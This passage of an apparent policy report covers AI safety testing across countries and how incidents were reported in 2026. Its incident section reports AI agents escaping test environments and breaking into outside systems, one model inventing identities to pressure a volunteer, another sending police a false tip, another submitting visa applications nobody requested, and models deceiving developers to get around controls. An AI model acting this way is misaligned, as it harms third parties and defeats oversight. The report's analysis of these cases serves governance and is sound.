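The language tests in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) used up to 699 prompts per language. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people at the institutes checked its verdicts. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. The AI judge's verdicts differed from people's on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers, so an institute that relied on the AI judge alone could have reported a quite different result from the same answers.

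Human annotators also disagreed. When one model gave similar answers in English and French about how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on, and the English annotator did not. However, more than 80 percent of the mismatches between English and other languages arose because the model had answered differently.

Translation sometimes changed the meaning of a prompt. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds harmless. Canadian testers found that one prompt meant to test for copyright violations was a request for T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright in Canada.

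Japan's repeat run shows how hard it can be to explain a difference between laboratories. In the main results, about 50 percent of the weaker model's answers to Japanese jailbreak prompts were acceptable. In Japan's run, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7 percent of the time, which implies that only about 36 percent of its answers were acceptable. The two laboratories ran the models on different systems, and Japan scored its run automatically, while people scored the main results. Either difference could have caused the gap.

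Chance is another possible cause. In the tests on fraud and data leaks, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave each agent 156 tasks per language and ran them once. The better agent passed about 46 percent on average. If two laboratories repeated such a test under identical conditions, then 95 percent of the time their scores would differ by no more than about

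1.96 × √(2 × 0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points. The limit would be lower if the agent nearly always passed the same tasks and failed the others. A single run can't show which is the case, so a second country should ask for repeated runs before it treats a gap of five or ten points as a real disagreement.

The hacking tests were more encouraging. The EU's AI Office and two other members ran them, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The testers made ten attempts at each puzzle, then changed the instructions, removed tools, raised the token limit and varied the "temperature", which controls how random a model's output is. Only temperature had a clear effect, and only on one of the two models. Small differences between laboratories may therefore matter less than feared.

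That finding may not hold for stronger models. Doubling the token limit barely helped in 2025 because one model usually stopped early and the other used its extra tokens unproductively. In 2026, GPT-5.5 did better in UK AISI's tests when the token limit was removed. As models improve, laboratories will have to recheck which settings matter.

The United States did not take part in the language tests or the July 2025 exercise, though AISI still lists it among the network's ten members. The other institutes did use some U.S. work, CAISI's version of one set of hacking puzzles.

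Kenya's institute, by contrast, wrote new fraud tasks and checked answers in Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running the models. They acknowledge that Kenya may still have been able to repeat the test. But an institute that only supplies questions has to trust whoever runs them. Institutes that test jointly will keep depending on one another unless more of them get the computers and model access to run tests themselves.

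### How Britain lost and regained early access

Britain and the United States have the closest testing partnership. In late 2024 their institutes jointly examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, running separate but complementary tests. In 2026 UK AISI was the only non-American body to get early access to the first Mythos model to judge its safety. Both governments also tested Fable 5 and Kimi K3.

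In September the White House interrupted this cooperation. Its Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the U.S. government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it initially offered only to some American organisations.

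A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. This is partly reasonable, because a model that can find flaws in government networks is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them. But Britain already shares some of its most sensitive intelligence with the United States, and its testers have found dangerous flaws in models before release, including in GPT-5. Testing in parallel would have given both governments more time to fix what they found.

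On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give Britain early access to models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra the following month, a few days before its launch, so at least one developer was doing so again.

The rules remain unclear. Two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner still listed as an open question whether the unpublished U.S. framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The reported reversal also concerned only Britain, so institutes in Japan, Canada or South Korea can't infer that they would get the same access. Another request to withhold a model from Britain could come just as suddenly.

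### The turn to national alternatives

Allies had already been shocked in June, when U.S. export controls cut off foreign users of Anthropic's two newest models. The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that some foreign governments doubted whether they could depend on the United States.

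Cameron Kerry was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led foreign customers to look for other suppliers. Kerry argues in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) that the June directive repeated the damage by treating allies as adversaries. Henna Virkkunen, the EU official in charge of technological sovereignty, called the directive "another wake-up call". Kerry adds that 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 projects to build their own AI. That figure shows how widespread the ambition is, but not how much the directive added to it, since governments had wanted their own AI for years.

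A national model would give a country's testers full access without foreign permission, but it wouldn't help them test the American models that their citizens and companies still use. Chinese open-weight models are a cheaper alternative, and the Asia Society suggests the directive may have pushed foreign companies and leaders to consider them. Washington can't switch off a downloaded model, but whoever downloads it would be responsible for the safeguards.

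Kerry recommends that the United States review even its leading models through the international network. This would give allies evidence they had helped produce, and might persuade some of them that they don't need a complete AI industry of their own. It would work only if Washington committed in advance to giving them early access, so that an official could not withdraw it whenever a model proved unusually capable.

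### The Paris Call and the United Nations

In response to Britain's brief loss of access, its government was preparing in October to call for international AI regulation, according to Butcher (2026) in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

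The alerts could be useful soon, because a government can act on a warning without accepting another country's whole testing system. The promise on testing is much weaker, because it has no deadline and lets the signatories decide when a test is appropriate. The signatories also set no common limits on risk, so two of them could get the same score on the same test and reach opposite decisions about the model.

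On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). China already prefers to handle AI through the UN and its own bodies, including a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The United States is the larger obstacle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised global governance of AI. Countries could still agree within a year on how to report a dangerous model. An inspection body with access to American and Chinese laboratories would take far longer, if either government ever accepted one.

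### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House and the State Department led the American side, and a regional department of the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. The talks did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. The only concrete result of that period was the Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

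Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. China announced a new dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but by midyear the United States had issued no matching statement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the trade negotiations that gave rise to the dialogue, was expected to play an important part, though he had a small staff and little experience with AI.

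The Asia Society argues that the talks face an "expertise-authority gap" as well as mistrust, because neither country has one institution that can both test frontier models and act on the results. CAISI is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because of his earlier work at Anthropic. The American security agencies have more power but are not built to run the full range of model tests. Officials who reach an agreement may therefore be unable to define a dangerous capability or make their own agencies act when a model has one.

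This explains well why the Geneva channel achieved so little, but it makes the American gap look wider than it is. In the Fable affair, the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, had both the expertise and the authority. It lacked a published rule for using them, and a Chinese negotiator would need to know that rule before relying on an American promise. The SI Force, which Trump created after the Asia Society wrote this, could settle who is responsible.

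Mistrust will be harder to remove. Chinese researchers say they need access to models to assess them properly, and American officials can easily take this as an attempt to get sensitive technology. Hacking is an especially awkward subject because the U.S. government accuses China of breaking into American infrastructure.

The Asia Society thinks biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be easier to discuss, because neither government wants other states or terrorists to acquire such weapons. The U.S. nuclear security agency has relevant experience, having tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks on classified systems since April 2024. The two sides could begin with methods and harmless practice questions, without exchanging models or secrets. Testers in both countries have already used the same tool, Inspect.

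## How incidents are reported, and how the regimes fared in 2026

Governments can also learn about a model's dangers when something goes wrong, if somebody notices and reports it. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly left developers' test environments and acted on other people's computers. Reporting laws covered these events poorly, so governments relied heavily on what developers noticed and chose to disclose.

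### What counts as an incident

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
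| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Largely the same as California | 72 hours | The new office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights; the Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
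| China's cybersecurity incident measures (from November 2025) | Damage to networks or data above a set size | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other companies | Regulators and, for critical infrastructure, the police | Fines under existing laws |
| SI Force's demand of October 2026 | "Incidents involving their models" | "Immediately" | The government, those affected and the public | None stated |

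California's law would not cover most of the events of 2026. A model breaking into a company and copying its files would not count as a reportable incident unless somebody was hurt or the damage was catastrophic. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. That counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

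The EU's Code comes closer, giving its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, once they know their model was involved. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten to report a death.

China has the shortest reporting deadlines, but its measures apply to whoever runs the damaged network. Reportable incidents include leaks of more than a million people's personal data. If a Chinese developer's AI agent broke into another company's network, the victim might have to report within hours while the developer had no duty to report under these measures.

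American agencies have written a definition that fits AI agents much better. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA defined a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if no outsider is affected. If an attacker tricks an agent with planted instructions, the attacker is the cause, so the event is not primarily a control incident. The agencies also want near-misses reported, because these could reveal a weak safeguard before it fails. But *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) confirms that the agencies' document is voluntary.

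### Whether the SI Force's demand is binding

The SI Force issued its demand on 9 October, after Anthropic told officials that its models had misused government and other systems. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement, which calls notification and repair "not optional". The article reports that officials described this as a mandate, but that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce it.

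The statement refers to a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies, apparently the September accord that Trump called "morally binding", but cites no statute or regulation. A White House task force can't create a legal duty for private companies by announcing one, so the demand had no legal force of its own.

The government's next steps also point to a voluntary system. At its October meeting, the task force discussed no new rules but put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of building a channel that companies could use to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan.

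To encourage reporting, the task force urged agencies in November to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to a CSIS newsletter relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). CSIS says the flexibility is for companies hit by AI-driven attacks, while Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says it is for AI companies. CSIS's version fits better with Constantin's *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026), which says the talks were about critical sectors. But a developer whose own agent caused the damage would need to know which account is right before making a frank report.

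A memorandum in early December gave agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reporting by easing companies' liability, according to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026). The South Korean outlet iNews24, citing Bloomberg, reports that the memorandum covers incidents companies have no legal duty to disclose, and that companies remain responsible for repairs and prevention.

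Binding federal rules on cyber incidents are also late. Under a 2022 law, operators of critical infrastructure will have to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) gave September as the expected date for the final rule. On 10 November, the rule was still waiting for White House review, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Like China's measures, the rule applies mainly to the victims of attacks.

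AI companies still had practical reasons to comply with the October demand. They had seen the Commerce Department force two Anthropic models offline in June, and a company that hid an incident could expect worse treatment the next time it needed the government's cooperation. But officials would have to find another legal power to punish that company.

### The year's main cases

| Event | When it happened | Who disclosed it, and when | Official response |
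|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reportedly took over a German website | May | OpenAI reported it to the European Commission; it became public by early September | The Commission looked into it |
| An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face | July | OpenAI, in July | A "kill switch" bill in Congress; questions from the Commission |
| Anthropic models gained access to three outside organisations | Summer | Anthropic | Questions from the Commission |
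| A Claude model acted against a real software project in a UK AISI test | July | UK AISI published its investigation in October | UK AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests |
| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | July | Anthropic found it in late September and told police in early October | Police criticised the delay |
| An Anthropic model submitted 20 U.S. visa applications | May and August | Anthropic found it in late September and told the State Department on 8 October | The SI Force's demand |

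California's law probably did not require a report in the Hugging Face case, because nobody is known to have been hurt and leaving a test environment does not necessarily amount to deceiving the developer. The EU's Code fits the event better, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to models that a company is still testing.

The White House was finishing its voluntary framework for testing models when OpenAI disclosed the breach. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework still had no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes a real-world incident. This is a serious omission because an unreleased model may be more capable than any model on sale, and testers may have switched off its safeguards.

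Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, formed an AI safety caucus in November, citing the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The caucus plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief lawmakers after incidents. It can't compel a company to attend, although congressional committees can issue subpoenas.

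In June, Commerce imposed export controls because people might misuse Fable 5. It announced no similar order after the summer's breaches, even though models had entered other organisations' systems. Export controls make more sense for a product that foreigners can buy than for an accident inside a laboratory, but the difference in response still shows how much American action depends on which legal powers are available.

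### Brussels asks questions

The Commission has used formal powers, though slowly. On 7 September its spokesperson said it was looking into the German case, in which thousands of OpenAI agents had allegedly ignored instructions. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that the Commission had received an incident report from the company. OpenAI therefore used a European reporting channel, but the public heard about the event roughly four months after it happened.

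In October the Commission's Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's breaches. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. A statute helps most in getting information from companies. The SI Force could tell Anthropic that it expected transparency, whereas the Commission could fine a company for misleading answers.

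On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that officials were assessing the two companies' replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU.

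The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers models that escape a test, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The exclusion has a good purpose. Developers need to try dangerous things in closed environments, and if every failed experiment could lead to a fine, they might run fewer tests or run them elsewhere.

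That purpose is much less persuasive once an agent reaches a stranger's computer. Under the Act, the exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could answer that this refers to deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and that nobody intended its agent to leave.

The Commission may have a stronger case under another provision, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks arising from the models' "development". People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The breach would then be evidence that a company with existing duties under the Act had prepared poorly. The argument is strongest if the company was testing a model already on the European market, because the exclusion covers only work done before a model's release there.

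The Commission can investigate now, but it gained its enforcement powers only after the Hugging Face breach and could not have ordered OpenAI to do anything in July.

### A government tester's own incident

The agent that invented identities to pressure a volunteer during UK AISI's July tests was a Claude model. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) says no harm resulted. When the testers replayed the scenario and told the model the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. When asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful.

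This was useful research. Anthropic examined the episode too and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

But Britain has no frontier AI law that would have required UK AISI to report the event to a regulator, and no regulator with the power to make it stop. The institute investigated its own mistake and decided when to pause and when its controls were good enough to resume. Its openness makes a cover-up seem unlikely, but even honest organisations can overlook their own errors, which is partly why Britain uses a separate investigator for aircraft accidents. As more governments test capable agents, they will need someone outside the testing team to investigate accidents.

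### Four months to notice, two weeks to report

The visa case was less dangerous but revealed more about detection. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy did not load, and the model submitted incomplete applications through the real State Department website. The department processed none of them and said nobody had hacked its systems.

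The model submitted one application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered them in late September, told the State Department on 8 October and published an account the next evening. It therefore took Anthropic at least 16 weeks to discover the first application, and another one to two and a half weeks to tell the department.

Every deadline for AI developers in the reporting laws starts when somebody discovers the incident or learns that a model was involved. If New York's 72-hour limit had applied, the State Department would have heard about the incident between five days and two weeks sooner. If Anthropic had noticed the first application within a day, the department would have heard about four months sooner, and the 19 applications in August might not have happened. Better monitoring would have made a much larger difference here than a shorter deadline, although legislators argue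 about the deadline's length.

The recipients did not identify the problem themselves either. The Philadelphia police got a false tip in July and learned only in October that a model had sent it. An incomplete form or an anonymous tip looks much the same whether a person or a model sends it, so outsiders are unlikely to detect these incidents unless agents identify themselves.

Probably no reporting law covered the visa applications, because they injured nobody and were far from catastrophic. American law punishes people who knowingly make false statements to a federal agency, but nobody had told the model to apply. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules, although experts doubt that existing American law covers agents acting on their own.

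Reliance on lawsuits may also discourage companies from reporting. Hoefer points out that a frank report of what failed and what the engineers knew helps other developers prevent a repeat, but also helps a plaintiff or prosecutor. Without some protection for these reports, a company's lawyers have good reason to keep them short, and near-misses are the easiest to leave out because nobody outside the company would otherwise discover them. Limited protection for the reports would be a sensible compromise, as long as the company still has to pay for the damage.

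It is also unsettled who is responsible for what when one company develops a model, another builds it into a product and a third uses it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which describes a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, lists clarifying these responsibilities as work still to do.

### Telling one government first

The cryptography findings of December were a different kind of incident, because the models had done what their developers wanted. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects internet traffic. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, said they had told the U.S. government first. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said newer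 American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were not affected.

Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to those standards faster. According to iNews24, it had also asked the companies to pause their research on breaking encryption. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the findings from the United States. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed that the findings were new and valid and that they concerned algorithms now in use.

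None of the AI reporting rules clearly required this disclosure, because no model had escaped, no network had been damaged and nobody had been hurt. The companies had good reason to keep the method secret, since publishing it would have helped attackers before defenders could replace the weak algorithms. Security researchers usually warn a product's maker privately and publish after the maker has had time to fix the flaw. A widely used algorithm has no single maker to warn, so it was reasonable to start with a national security agency.

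However, the arrangement gave the United States a large advantage, because the NSA can use a weakness in encryption for spying as well as for defence. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to its industry ministry within two days, and Western researchers have warned that this gives Chinese spies early knowledge of flaws. The American companies went to their government voluntarily and soon told the public that a problem existed, but other countries have similar reason to worry that American spies will learn of flaws early.

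British officials could confirm the finding because Washington briefed them. Governments that were not briefed had only a statement that named no algorithms, so their banks and ministries could not tell which of their systems were at risk. They could still follow the advice to move to the newer standards, which was right in any case.

### What an absence of incidents means

Two American companies and one British institute account for the best-documented cases of 2026. It would be a mistake to conclude that their countries have the most dangerous laboratories. The number of incidents a country reports is roughly

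reports = incidents × share noticed × share published.

A short list of reported incidents can be a bad sign, because a country may have many incidents but detect and publish few of them. Suppose one country has 20 incidents, detects 80 percent of them and publishes 75 percent of those, so it reports 12. Another has 100 incidents, detects 10 percent and publishes 20 percent of those, so it reports two, although it had five times as many incidents.

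Some evidence suggests that similar incidents happen elsewhere. The Chinese developer MiniMax, for example, found that its M4 model could escape a test environment. China's incident measures might not have required a report if the damage stayed small. Russia has published no comparable account of a frontier model. Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Singapore have fewer companies testing powerful agents, so they may have had fewer incidents, but their governments cannot be sure without examining developers' logs. Anthropic itself did not find the visa applications until late September, so it could not have reported them earlier.

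## How relative readiness can be measured

A country's readiness can be measured by whether it can do each of the things that a convincing demonstration of safety requires. This is more useful than counting incidents, which is a poor way to compare countries because those that look hardest find the most. Counting laws or safety institutes is not much better, since a law may go unenforced and an institute may never test a model.

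| Criterion | What to look for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Testers get the version that will go on sale, before release, with safeguards on and off | A result for a different version may not hold |
| Technical skill | Testers can build hard tests and bring out a model's best performance | Weak testers can mistake their own failure for the model's |
| Stated pass marks | Someone sets the unacceptable result before the test and publishes it | Without a limit, officials can justify any decision afterwards |
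| Independence | The tester's income, career and future access don't depend on the result | People who want a particular answer may stop looking once they find it |
| Power to act | An official can delay, restrict or withdraw a model | A developer can ignore a warning that has no consequences |
| Evidence outsiders can check | Methods and results are public, or a second team can repeat the work | Nobody else can otherwise tell a careful test from a careless one |

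It is better to report the results for the six criteria separately than to combine them into one score. If each criterion were scored from 0 to 1, an average could hide a serious gap. A country with full marks on five criteria but no power to act would get 5/6, or about 0.83, even though it could do nothing about a model that failed every test. A country with 0.6 on everything would get only 0.6. Multiplying the scores would penalize gaps too heavily. The first country would get zero, even if its warnings often persuaded developers to fix their models, and the second would get 0.6⁶, or about 0.05.

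### Money and staff

Budgets and staff numbers are the easiest inputs to count, but governments report them in different ways and for different dates.

| Body | Budget | Staff | Date and caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | $10 million from Congress, or about $15 million with a loan | Unclear | Fiscal year 2026; the loan is temporary |
| UK AISI | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | First half of 2026, before an increase in October |
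| EU AI Office | Unclear for model testing | More than 140, including over 40 in the safety unit | Mid-2026; most staff do other work |
| Japan's institute | Unclear | About 30 | 2025; the government planned to expand it to about 200 |
| South Korea's institute | Unclear | At least 30 planned | Plan from its opening in November 2024 |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million over five years | Unclear | Announced in 2024 |
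| China's CnAISDA | Unclear | No testers of its own | A network whose members do the testing |

The Associated Press, in an article carried by ABC News, puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, UK AISI. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. IFP, a Washington think tank, counts about half of the loan towards 2026, which brings CAISI's total that year to about $15 million, closer to one-sixth of UK AISI's budget. The comparison still exaggerates the difference in testing, because CAISI can borrow specialists from other agencies, while UK AISI's budget also pays for research into making models safer.

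IFP estimates that even a "limited" CAISI, able to run basic evaluations and write initial standards, would need $26 million a year. The House bill to put the centre into law authorises only $20 million, and Congress would still have to provide the money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. More money would not solve the whole problem. Federal salaries stop at around $250,000, a fraction of what AI companies pay, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*.

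British funding is growing faster. The government's June 2025 spending review gave UK AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million but did not specify the period it covers. Spread over three years, the increase alone would provide about five times CAISI's annual appropriation each year. UK AISI also has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion, which don't appear in its annual budget.

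The EU AI Office's total of 140 staff is a misleading measure of readiness because only 40 of them work in its safety unit. Most of those 40 have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people across the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. If the Commission fills them all, the two units will have about 111 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

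The Commission has had trouble filling senior technical posts in its AI Office. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office still lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser, months after applications for the adviser job closed. The Commission has since appointed Oxford professor Alessandro Abate as chief scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts now supports the office. The panel adds expertise but can't replace full-time staff who run tests every week.

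A larger budget improves the evidence only if testers spend it on the right things. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports UK AISI's warning in July that cheap tests can understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Yet the 23 completed runs on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network, probably cost less than $10,000 in model use. At the median prices, they total about $6,700 (12 × $168 + 11 × $429). Designing and building the network took five months of skilled work. For such a test, a government short of specialists would gain little from a larger computing budget.

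### What the published rankings measure

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which covers nearly every country. In the 2024 edition, a country's overall score was the simple average of its scores for government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The government score was the average of four others, for vision, governance and ethics, digital capacity, and adaptability. The vision score depended on whether the country had a national AI strategy.

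A country that published its first strategy could therefore raise its vision score from 0 to 100 and its total by

100 × 1/4 × 1/3 ≈ 8.3 points.

That is more than the seven or so points that separated the United States, in first place that year, from South Korea, in third. The technology part included the number of large start-ups. Having a strategy or a successful start-up does not show whether a country's officials can test a frontier model. Oxford Insights reorganised the index in 2025, but it is still meant to assess how well governments can use and support AI. It is a reasonable guide to that, and is misleading only when quoted as a measure of safety.

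The Global AI Vibrancy Tool, a companion to Stanford's AI Index, ranks countries by combining measures such as research papers, investment, new models and laws. Users can change the weights, which is more honest than presenting one set as correct. Its measures of responsible AI rely on counts of conference papers. Britain ranked third in the 2024 version, behind the United States and China, but fell to fifth a year later, when India was third. That fall would have misled anyone using the ranking to judge safety, because UK AISI had not become worse at testing.

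The Global Index for AI Safety, led by Zeng Yi, head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, comes closer to the subject. It compares 40 countries on their institutions, policies, research, international participation and preparation for extreme risks. But a government can have most of these without being able to test a model. The OECD article *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts 11 jurisdictions with safety institutes or similar bodies. A ranking that gave each of them a point would treat an institute with 100 technical staff the same as one that mainly coordinates other people's work.

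Detailed comparative studies avoid some of these problems. CSIS compared nine frontier AI frameworks and concluded that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law. This is useful evidence about the scope of European law, but not about whether the AI Office would notice that a developer had tested its model badly. The Asia Society's study is the best published guide to two of the six criteria, expertise and authority, because it compares them directly, but it covers only the United States and China.

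### One closed model in five places

This example uses an imaginary closed model called Heron. A Californian company with annual revenue of $5 billion trained it using 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and plans to launch it in December 2026. With its safeguards off, Heron can take over a defended company network in most attempts. Its developer has testing agreements with CAISI and UK AISI and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Leading American developers don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so for China, the example also assumes that a local partner files the service.

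| Place | Evidence on launch day | Who could see it | Who could stop the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Results from CAISI and perhaps the NSA; the company's safety framework and report on Heron | Officials see the government's results; anyone can read the company's documents | Nobody under the voluntary framework; the Commerce Department, if it used export controls again |
| United Kingdom | UK AISI's results, if it had access in time | The institute, the company and other officials; probably the public later | Nobody |
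| European Union | The company's risk report, usually with some outside evaluation | The AI Office; the public might get a summary | Nobody in advance; the Commission could restrict or withdraw Heron afterwards |
| South Korea | A risk assessment, if Heron meets all the law's conditions | The science ministry | Nobody in advance; the ministry could order corrections afterwards |
| China | The filing's safety assessment and officials' own trials of the chatbot | Regulators; the public sees a filing number | The internet regulator, by not accepting the filing |

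American officials would probably know the most about Heron's hacking ability, because they could have had the model for up to 30 days and measured it against a classified benchmark. But a hospital in Ohio could not learn from their results whether to prepare for attacks unless the government chose to warn it.

In Britain, the timing of the test would matter as much as its quality. UK AISI examined GPT-6.2 Astra a few days before its launch and published the Zero Energy results about two weeks after the launch. If Heron followed the same schedule, British officials would know on launch day that Heron could take over a network, but a London bank would have to rely on whatever the developer had disclosed until the results were published.

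The EU's AI Office would have a document explaining why the company considered Heron's risks acceptable. It could question the explanation and, if the answers were poor, demand access to the model and run tests, but these steps would take longer than a launch. South Korea's ministry might have nothing, because officials said in January that no model yet met all the law's conditions. A South Korean company's best evidence on launch day could well be the report that California law requires the developer to publish.

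China's regulator would have the clearest power to stop Heron, but under the published standard it would not measure the ability that makes Heron dangerous. Officials would know how often Heron answered political questions acceptably, so a model that could break into a power company might still pass if it gave safe answers about history.

The five governments could reach different decisions from the same evidence. None has published a limit on how much hacking ability it would accept in a model. The NSA's secret threshold determines which models are labeled "covered frontier models", but crossing it doesn't mean a model has failed.

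### Heron with open weights

If the company instead published Heron's parameters, outsiders could check its abilities much more easily. South Korean and Japanese testers would no longer need the company's permission, and any university with enough computers could repeat UK AISI's test. But the evidence on launch day might be worse, because the White House's voluntary framework leaves out open-weight models. CAISI could still examine Heron early under its own agreement with the company.

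Governments would lose most of their power over Heron after its launch. The Commission could order the company to take Heron down, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies. China could block a public chatbot built on Heron, but that wouldn't affect copies abroad. Tests of Heron's safeguards would also lose most of their value, as with any open-weight model.

Publishing the weights would therefore improve a government's readiness on two of the six criteria, access and outside checking, but badly weaken it on a third, the power to act. A government that relied on recalling dangerous models would be much less ready for the open version of Heron than for the closed one, even with the same laws and staff.

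### Who is ahead

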